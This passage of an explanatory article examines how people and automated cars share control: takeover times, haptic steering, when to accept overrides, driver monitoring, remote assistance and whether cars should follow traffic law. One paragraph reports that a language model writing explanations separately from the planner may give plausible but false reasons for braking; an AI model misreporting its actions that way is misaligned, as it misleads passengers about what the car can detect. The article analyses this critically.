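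Waymo did identify a cause in an older case, from 2024, when its cars kept honking at each other while parking overnight in a San Francisco lot and woke the neighbours. It had programmed the cars to sound the horn when another vehicle reversed too close to them. IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* says the company hadn't expected the feature to activate so often there, and changed the software. A horn makes sense as a warning to a careless human driver, but it is a nuisance when many automated cars are manoeuvring in the same car park.

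Two cars could get stuck if they follow the same rule, though this may not be what happened in Austin. Suppose each car waits 3 seconds, moves forward, and stops if the other moves too. They could start and stop together forever. If each instead picks a wait of 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds at random, they will pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the chance of three ties in a row is 1 in 64. The cars could also agree by radio on who goes first, but that would require a shared standard and wouldn't help with human drivers.

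### Do explanations help passengers understand, or only feel better?

During the November stand-off, the Cybercab's screen still displayed "Arriving soon", so the passenger could not learn from it why the car had stopped or what it would do next.

The content of a car's explanation can affect both how people drive and how they feel. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages with 64 people in a simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself. Messages that described only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. People preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Hearing both kinds of information produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. These people still had to drive, so they could use the warnings in a way that a taxi passenger can't.

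For passengers, researchers more often measure comfort and trust. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that were sometimes wrong. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of how well it drove, even though the driving was identical. Trusting a car less when it misdescribes the road is reasonable, because the mistake may come from a fault in its sensing. But since explanations affected how people judged identical driving, a fluent one might also make poor driving seem better.

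There is a greater risk that an explanation will misstate why the car acted when a language model writes it separately from the software that plans the path. The model can give a plausible reason for braking, such as a pedestrian near the kerb, when the planner reacted to a shadow. The passenger would feel reassured but get a false idea of what the car can detect. That works against calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system only as far as its abilities justify.

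A better test of understanding is to pause the ride, ask passengers what the car will do next or which objects it has detected, and compare their answers with the car's records. If an explanation makes passengers more comfortable but their answers no more accurate, it hasn't improved their understanding. The added comfort may still be worthwhile for a nervous passenger on a safe ride, but it isn't enough for someone who has to decide whether to press the button that makes the car pull over.

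## How should a person and the car share control?

Understanding what the car is doing matters most to someone who may have to intervene. This person could be a driver watching the road, a driver who has been reading, or an employee in another state. These people have very different amounts of time to act.

| Arrangement | Who drives | What the person does | When the car needs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
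| Supervision (Level 2) | The system, with the driver responsible | Watches the road and corrects mistakes | At any moment, often without warning |
| Takeover on request (Level 3) | The system, until the person responds | Does something else, then drives | Some seconds after a request |
| Shared control | Both at once | Steers or brakes along with the automation | All the time |
| Remote assistance (Level 4) | The system | Answers the car's questions from an office | When the car is unsure and can wait |

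### Why better automation can make the person's job harder

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. That includes the hardest moments, which the operator is now less practiced at handling because the machine does the routine work. Between those moments, the operator has to watch a machine that is nearly always right, which people do badly.

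Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a mistake every 20 km that the driver has to correct (all numbers here are illustrative). Someone who drives 15,000 km a year makes 750 corrections and always expects another. An improved version makes a mistake every 5,000 km, or three a year. A driver who misses 0.1% of the first system's mistakes misses 0.75 a year, the same number as a driver who misses 25% of the improved system's mistakes. The improvement therefore makes the car safer only if the driver's attention doesn't decline too far.

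Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but a car owner in the United States doesn't need any simulator training to use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system available by subscription for $99 a month (Digital Trends, 2026).

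Paying someone to watch doesn't solve the problem either. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had trouble classifying her, and the employee supervising the car was looking at a screen.

### How long does it take to take over?

A Level 3 car asks the person to take over and keeps driving while they respond. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the person touches the wheel or pedals, or starts to steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

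People responded to takeover requests faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. They were also faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment, so real drivers may be slower than the studies suggest, because their first takeover could come after months of uneventful trips.

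An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more when the average was longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume driving when there was no emergency. Some took about 2 seconds and others more than 25. A slow response isn't necessarily bad here, because a careful driver may look around first.

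Drivers can touch the wheel much sooner than they can understand the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placement of the cars improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

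At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds, 300 metres in 10 seconds and 600 metres in 20. A driver with only a few seconds to respond may manage to brake in the same lane, but changing lanes safely requires knowing how fast the car behind is approaching. Drivers in a simulator experiment needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over control (Merat et al., 2014).

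Weaver and DeLucia (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of 48 articles on how well people drive after taking over from the car. Doing another task beforehand made people drive worse, especially if the task used the same senses or movements as driving. The extra information that cars displayed during takeovers made no clear difference. They found only weak evidence that shorter warnings led to worse driving, but this doesn't show that very short warnings are safe.

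A Level 3 system can ask the driver early to take over if it can predict when its motorway section will end. It can't predict that a mattress will fall off a lorry, so it has to handle the first few seconds itself. This is easier at low speeds, since a car travelling at 60 km/h covers only 167 metres in 10 seconds, which helps explain why Mercedes-Benz began with traffic jams.

Level 2 leaves less room for error because the driver may get no request to take over. They have to notice the car's mistake, work out what to do and act before the car hits something.

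### What happens when both of them steer?

Shared control avoids an abrupt handover because the person never stops driving. In haptic shared control, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the angle the automation would choose. The driver feels the push and can follow or resist it.

Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested haptic shared control with 42 people on simulated bends, in *Sharing Control With Haptics*. Compared with steering alone, it reduced the largest sideways errors by 11%, and people reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often. Full automation reduced the errors by 35%, so sharing control gave up some accuracy to keep the driver involved rather than only supervising. On a bend, the driver and the automation share the goal of following the road, so the experiment didn't test what happens when their goals differ.

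The simplest way to combine two steering commands is a weighted average, known as blending:

command = α × human + (1 − α) × automation

The person's share of control, α (alpha), ranges from 0 to 1. If the driver steers 4 degrees left and the automation steers 2 degrees left, an α of 0.5 weights them equally and turns the wheels 3 degrees left, which is a sensible compromise.

But suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, with room to pass on both sides. The driver steers 6 degrees left and the automation steers 6 degrees right, and either plan would be safe alone. Counting left as positive, the command is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0, so the car drives straight into the obstacle.

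Changing α may not help. If the car must turn at least 4 degrees left or right to get past (also an illustrative figure), any α between about 0.17 and 0.83 leads to a collision.

With a haptic wheel, the driver can change α by gripping harder. The driver's arms and the motor act roughly like two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own angle. If we ignore the wheel's tendency to centre itself, it settles where

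α = driver's stiffness / (driver's stiffness + motor's stiffness)

If the driver's arms are four times as stiff as the motor, α is 0.8 and the wheels turn 3.6 degrees left, which is still not enough. The driver at least feels the motor resisting. If software blends the two commands and the wheel gives no feedback, the driver may not know why the car isn't turning.

A better method is to settle which side to pass on before blending the driver's steering with the car's. The planner can prepare one path to the left and one to the right, then use the driver's steering as evidence of which they prefer. Once the driver and the car are aiming for the same side, averaging 4 degrees left with 6 degrees left is harmless. But the driver may be steering left because they haven't seen a lorry coming, so the car also needs a rule for when to accept the driver's choice.

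### When should the car accept an override?

An override is useful if the person knows something the software doesn't, and dangerous if the person is mistaken. A simple calculation shows how accurate the person has to be.

Suppose the car is considering an action worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −8 with probability 0.3, while stopping is worth 0. The numbers are illustrative. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1, so the car should stop. If a person can approve or veto the action and makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value is

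0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 8 × e = 1.4 − 3.8e

This is better than stopping, but only when e is below about 37%. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) similarly concluded that a machine unsure what a person wants has a reason to let them switch it off, if the person decides well enough.

The person's error rate depends on how long they have had to look. If it is 45% after one second and 10% after ten, asking is worth about −0.3 after one second and 1.02 after ten. The car should stop if the person has only one second to look, and ask if they have ten and the car can wait safely. On a motorway with traffic close behind, stopping might be worth −3, which would make even acting alone better than stopping.

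The 37% threshold also depends on the person being equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions. A bored supervisor who approves everything is wrong only 30% of the time, which is below the threshold, but never stops a bad action. The expected value is therefore −1, the same as with no supervisor.

As the car improves, the person has to improve too to keep adding value. If the car's action is good 95% of the time, acting alone is worth 1.5 and asking the person is worth 1.9 − 2.3e, where e is the person's error rate. Asking is then better only if e is below about 17%. But as the car improves, the person also gets less practice, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

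What the person is trying to make the car do also matters. A driver who brakes unnecessarily usually loses a few seconds, although this can cause a rear-end crash, while one who accelerates unnecessarily can kill someone. Level 2 systems generally defer to the driver in both cases, because the driver is responsible and must be able to correct the software.

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows the risk of a car accepting any acceleration its driver demands. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's first findings, published on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla Model 3 had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car went straight through a junction where the road ended and hit a house at more than 70 mph. The speed limit was 30 mph. The crash killed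 Martha Avila, 76, who was in the house, and the driver had minor injuries.

These findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash, as The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* points out. But they are preliminary, and NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause or why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver may have done it deliberately, confused the pedals or had a medical problem. The findings also don't show what the steering system was doing after the override.

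Should a car obey a driver who demands full power on a 30 mph street that is about to end? Refusing outright would be risky, because the driver may need to accelerate off a railway crossing or when the software detects an obstacle that isn't there. One compromise is to accept braking and moderate acceleration immediately, but limit power when the driver demands far more speed than the road allows or accelerates towards a detected obstacle. The driver could override the limit by releasing the pedal and pressing it again. This would delay acceleration in a real emergency by about a second and might not stop someone determined to speed, but it could help when a driver is confused or unconscious.

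### Does the driver trust the system too much?

Overrides only help if the driver is paying attention, which depends partly on how much they trust the car. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See explain that people who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, while people who trust it too little ignore help that would have made them safer.

A driver's trust needs to match the system's reliability in each kind of situation, not only on average. If a system handles 99.99% of motorway bends but only 80% of closed lanes, a driver who rates it as "very good" may be right about bends but dangerously overconfident about closed lanes. Drivers rarely discover this mistake in ordinary driving because they meet far more bends than closed lanes.

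A long run of good trips is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. After 500 trips without a failure, a driver can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 / 500, or 0.6% a trip, which is one failure every 167 trips. Even that assumes every trip carries the same risk. When drivers overrate this evidence and become less vigilant, researchers call it complacency.

Names and advertising can make drivers' overreliance on automation worse. When someone asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", as Digital Trends reports. Nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel. After Germany's transport ministry called the system's name misleading, Tesla offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, but it hasn't changed the American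 name.

A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 may be an extreme case of complacency. Shortly before midnight, the California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that a Tesla drove into the closure at motorway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that two others standing behind the patrol car ran clear. Investigators said the 22-year-old driver was not drunk. He told them that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

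The dashcam video confirms that the car drove past the flares and cones, but it doesn't confirm the driver's account. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently established that the system was on, and that the patrol had not released the car's model or software version. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) adds that the patrol did not say whether the system was engaged throughout. The car's data logs may settle this.

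If the driver's account is right, two safeguards failed. The software didn't respond adequately to a closed road, and the car's monitoring didn't wake the sleeping driver or stop the car in time. If the system was off, the crash is evidence about tired drivers, not automation. In either case, the driver was responsible for watching the road.

### What can driver monitoring establish?

Driver monitoring is meant to detect inattention before it causes a crash. Some systems measure force on the steering wheel. Others track the driver's face and eyes with a cabin camera, which has been Tesla's main method since 2024. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a warning, then adds sounds, and may eventually slow down or block the driver from using the driver-assistance system again.

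A camera can measure where a driver is looking but not what they understand. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes, following another vehicle that then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

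Monitoring is still useful, since a driver looking at the road is better placed to act than one who is asleep. But passing an attention check is weak evidence that a driver is ready to intervene. A stronger test would measure whether drivers notice and correct mistakes, without putting them in real danger.

Alerts also have to be accurate enough for drivers to take them seriously. Suppose a driver is dangerously drowsy in 1% of the intervals that a monitor checks. If it detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the share of its alerts that are correct is

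0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = about 16%

More than four in five alerts would be false, even with a monitor that sounds accurate. This figure is illustrative, but frequent false alerts are why designers usually start with a mild warning and escalate only if the signs continue.

Real-world evidence suggests that existing safeguards have been too weak. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems, including their attention monitoring, and gave 11 its lowest grade. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because regulators considered the controls on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy made warnings more prominent and added checks. Digital Trends reports that in April 2024 the road-safety regulator NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate,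 citing crashes in cars that already had it.

Those crashes don't show how many others the update prevented. Researchers would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, for similar drivers and roads. Findings about Autopilot may not apply to Full Self-Driving, which is a different product.

### What may a remote assistant decide?

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it sometimes needs help from remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff worked. Their replies show that the companies give these workers different amounts of authority.

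*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff can give Aurora's driverless lorries information or advice about situations such as an unusual road closure, but can't drive them. The lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Staff at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

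Tesla allows its remote operators to do more. It told the senator that they can change a robotaxi's path and, as a last resort, drive the car themselves. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

Remote staff also help after crashes. The NTSB found that after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

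Delay limits what a person can usefully do from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres during the shorter delay and 5 metres during the longer one. A full exchange also includes the time the person takes to look and answer, which Waymo puts at a matter of seconds. In five seconds, the car would travel 100 metres.

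Advice can therefore help a car that has stopped at a strange obstacle, but not one about to hit a cyclist. A remote driver has a harder problem, because every steering correction depends on a delayed picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that set a limit on delay for remote assistance.

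Average delays can also hide poor connections. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case is 500 milliseconds. Zoox gave a worst case of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave the senator's office neither figure. Several companies say their cars are designed to stop safely, often at the side of the road, if nobody responds in time.

Staffing is another limit. Waymo said in February that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request takes 30 seconds, the team can answer 140 a minute, which may be ample on a normal day. But if 700 requests arrive at once, the last car waits about five minutes. These request numbers are illustrative, but a similar surge overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut.

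### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school-bus case in January raises doubts about that. The NTSB found that the Waymo stopped and sent an assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

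Waymo had already recalled its cars' software the previous month, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). The car had been right to stop, but the assistant's answer overrode that decision.

The companies' assurance is more convincing when the software can check an assistant's advice. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist whom the sensors have detected, the software can reject it. But the Waymo requested help with the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for checking the answer. Companies could make the car wait whenever its cameras still detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant says. A second assistant could also check the answer, though two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same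 mistake.

The senator's report criticises Waymo for employing about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It is reasonable to ask whether this makes the service less safe, but overseas staffing can't explain the mistake in Austin, because that assistant was in Michigan.

Robotaxi companies and their critics disagree about how much human help a driverless service can use and still call itself autonomous. Waymo argues that the number of requests for help doesn't matter, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers and the number per mile is falling. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant together are acceptably safe, not whether robotaxis have remote assistants.

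Koopman's test is the more useful one, because a passenger is exposed to the combined system. Applying it would require knowing how often an assistant's answer changes what the car does and how often that answer is wrong. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene.

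## Should the car drive as the law says or as people do?

Somebody has to define good driving, whether a driver, a remote assistant or the software makes the decisions. The obvious standard is traffic law, which most people break in small ways, such as driving slightly over the speed limit. Other road users come to expect this, so a car that obeys every rule can surprise or obstruct them. But if the software copies human drivers instead, every car that runs it will break the law.

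### Going around a delivery van

Suppose a van stops to unload on a two-lane street with a double yellow line. American drivers generally may not cross that line to overtake, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. Most would check for oncoming cars and go around. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, gave this example of conflicting rules in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025).

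Engineers can make the line a hard constraint, so the planner discards every path that crosses it and the car waits until the van leaves. They can make crossing it a penalty in the objective function, so the car crosses if the delay is long enough. Or they can write an exception that allows crossing only under stated conditions, such as when the obstruction is stationary and the car can see far enough ahead.

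The planner can calculate what "far enough" means. If passing the van takes 5 seconds at 9 metres per second, the car travels 45 metres in the wrong lane. An oncoming car at 13 metres per second covers 65 metres in that time, so the planner needs at least 110 metres of clear road. The table compares the three designs. The penalty for crossing is equivalent to 60 seconds of delay plus the expected harm from a crash. These numbers are illustrative.

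| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of crossing | Hard constraint | Penalty | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van unloading, long clear view | 480 | 62 | Wait | Cross | Cross |
| Van unloading, bend 80 metres ahead | 480 | 100 | Wait | Cross | Wait |
| Slow tractor, long clear view | 90 | 70 | Wait | Cross | Wait |

Raising the penalty from 60 to 450 would make the car behave sensibly in all three cases, but only because the van takes eight minutes to unload. If unloading took ten minutes, the car would pull out before the bend, and if it took five, the car would wait behind the van on a clear road. A written exception avoids this problem because its conditions don't depend on how long the car has waited.

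However, someone has to think of each exception in advance, and the software has to recognise when it applies. If a car mistook the last vehicle in a queue at a red light for a parked van, it would pull into the oncoming lane just before a junction.

Sometimes the law already includes the exception. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A car in Britain could legally pass the van, so part of the conflict comes from how each country writes its rules.

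### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars used to be known for their caution and would let other drivers go first at a stop sign. In 2025 the company set out to make them "confidently assertive", and they now go around delivery vans. Ludwick told Bindley that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive.

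David Margines, also a product manager at Waymo, argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers, as SFist reported in June 2025. That is plausible, but people's expectations differ. SFist describes cars starting to roll when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, which the driver behind may expect but the pedestrian may not. One man told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard when it accelerated just after he had walked past the front of it.

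People noticed other changes too. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

Passengers had mixed reactions. One frequent rider used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, and was once stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now takes them there and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, but sometimes feels they pass too close to other cars. This fits the earlier evidence that people want different driving styles for different tasks.

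In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. They switched on their lights and the car pulled over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and said the company would look into it. The officers couldn't issue a ticket, because California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver.

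Unlike the manoeuvre around the van, that U-turn doesn't seem to be explained by a conflict between rules. The car may have missed the sign, in which case the turn had nothing to do with assertiveness. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents. Bindley's other examples also come from people who noticed something unusual, so they show that the cars' behaviour changed but not how often the cars break the law. Violations per mile before and after the updates would be better evidence.

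### What crash rates leave out

The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that on driverless trips between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

Companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept the roughly 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

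The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

The figure for human drivers includes drunk and reckless ones. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, Domonoske (2026) notes that many safety experts would rather compare automated cars with professional drivers, or at least with people driving well. The data also end before Waymo's cars became more assertive in 2025, so we can't tell from them whether the new style is safer.

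*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did into human-driven ones. This weakens the argument that automated cars should drive more assertively because hesitant cars are easy to hit. Rear-end collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the earlier Californian analysis, but they can be a large share of crashes even when there are few crashes overall. The better argument for assertiveness is that a timid car gets in people's way.

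Most obstruction and illegal driving ends without a crash, so crash rates can't measure either. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet makes one illegal U-turn every 1,000 miles and that one in 100,000 of those turns causes a crash. Over 50 million miles, the fleet would make 50,000 illegal turns and cause half a crash on average, which would be undetectable in a total of 64 crashes.

The same applies to courtesy. In Los Angeles, Domonoske watched the Waymo she had ordered block a junction for about four minutes while construction workers tried to get a large truck through. The delay inconvenienced everyone there but didn't affect the crash rate. A regulator who cares about such things has to measure them directly, for example by counting violations and estimating how long the cars delay other people.

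### From rolling stops to "Mad Max"

Tesla has let drivers choose how assertive the car should be. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, January 2022) describes three profiles in a test version of Full Self-Driving: Chill, Average and Assertive. In two of them, the car would make a rolling stop, passing a stop sign slowly without fully stopping.

Tesla's software allowed rolling stops at up to 5.6 mph, but only if every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software had detected nobody moving nearby. NHTSA still considered the feature a safety risk. In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update, although it knew of no crashes the feature had caused.

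The number of cars helps explain why the regulator didn't wait for a crash. One person rolling past a stop sign adds very little risk. But if 54,000 cars each did it ten times a day, they would do it about 197 million times a year. If one rolling stop in 10 million caused a crash (again an illustrative rate), there would be about 20 extra crashes a year. On the other hand, a single update ended the practice across the fleet, which no campaign could do with human drivers.

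In October 2025 Tesla introduced new profiles with version 14 of the software. It describes them in its owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
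| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

The Autopian objected that Tesla had deliberately designed its Mad Max mode to be able to break speed limits. Reports soon followed of cars in this mode speeding and rolling past stop signs. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* says NHTSA asked Tesla for more information, but also said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

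The same update changed how drivers control speed. Previously, they could set a maximum as a percentage above the speed limit, called an offset. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal of this setting to July 2026. But TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) quotes Tesla's release notes, which show that in October 2025 the steering-wheel control began selecting a profile instead of a precise offset.

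Cars got the change at different times. Tessie's *Version 2026.20.5.1*, a record of a 2026 release, includes the same note, which may explain the July date. Tesla still lists the offset in a manual for older Model S cars, and European drivers still have a version of it.

Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that Chill and Standard can both exceed the speed limit, so in cars without the offset, a driver who wants to stay within it has to choose Sloth. Sloth also changes lanes more cautiously, so the driver can't combine a legal speed with brisk lane changes. But Tesla has made Sloth the default for new users, so they at least have to change a setting before the car can speed.

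Tesla doesn't plan to restore the offset. Teslarati reports that in August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern" and said the company was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. But a driver who doesn't correct a speeding car may not have noticed the speed, and speeding would still be illegal even if the car correctly inferred that the driver likes to speed.

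### Who answers for a violation?

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of a Tesla driver they had stopped for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. "I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The police replied that driver-assistance technology does not replace the driver. Tesla also tells owners in its manual that they are driving the car at all times.

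Holding the driver responsible is reasonable when they selected the behaviour or could easily have stopped it. Someone who picks Tesla's Mad Max mode can see the speedometer and can brake. But that doesn't excuse Tesla, which decided to offer a mode that exceeds the speed limit. The driver can deserve the ticket, and the regulator can still make Tesla change the software, as it did with rolling stops.

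A driver writing in Electrek (2026) argued that if Tesla wants him to be accountable for the car's speed, it should let him set it. That seems right, because a driver who sets a 10% offset in a 45 mph zone knows that the car will aim for no more than 49.5 mph, while a driver using Hurry has to watch the speedometer to see how fast the car goes. The driver can still be responsible for the car's speed, but the design makes it harder than necessary to obey the law.

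Some violations happen too quickly for the driver to prevent. Suppose a Level 2 car waiting at a red light, 2 metres from the stop line, suddenly accelerates at 2 m/s². It crosses the line in about 1.4 seconds. Even with a warning, drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average to respond.

NHTSA is considering this problem in its investigation of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens* reports that the agency plans to assess whether drivers had a warning or enough time to respond. If they had neither, a recall would be more useful than fines, which would punish drivers for violations they couldn't prevent and wouldn't stop the software from repeating them.

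In a driverless taxi, nobody on board chooses the speed. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) contrasts the robotaxis with Mad Max, a driving profile that a driver selects while remaining responsible. The file covers an estimated 1,000 cars, and the evidence is three videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes or injuries.

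NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation in response to the petition. It had made no finding against Tesla by 19 October, when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) described the case.

Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, or why. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or when lights are flashing. A car that failed to detect the lights needs better sensing, whereas a car that detected them but kept up with speeding traffic needs a different objective function. In both cases the company is responsible, because a passenger in the back can't choose the speed or be expected to monitor it.

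California has changed its law since the San Bruno U-turn. From July 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls companies' operating permits. The notice carries no automatic fine, but a large company probably has more to fear from losing a permit than from a fine of a few hundred dollars.

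### How laws define a good driver

Some laws compare the car with a good human driver instead of listing every correct decision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average for all drivers, some of whom are drunk or tired, so the IIHS comparison doesn't show whether Waymo would meet it.

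Under the Act, a self-driving car must also be able to travel legally, which means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. That allows for an occasional mistake, such as misreading a dirty sign. A feature that breaks a rule on purpose would be harder to defend, because the risk of an infraction is close to 100% whenever the feature is active.

The Act also sets out who is responsible for many violations. If a car is driving itself but needs someone ready to take over, that person is generally not guilty of offences arising from how it drives. The regulator can act against the company that the government has authorised to answer for the car. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

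The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules uses a similar standard, a "competent and careful" human driver. Its Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, quantifies part of this standard. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and can then brake at up to about 7.6 m/s². The system must avoid any cut-in collision that this driver could have avoided.

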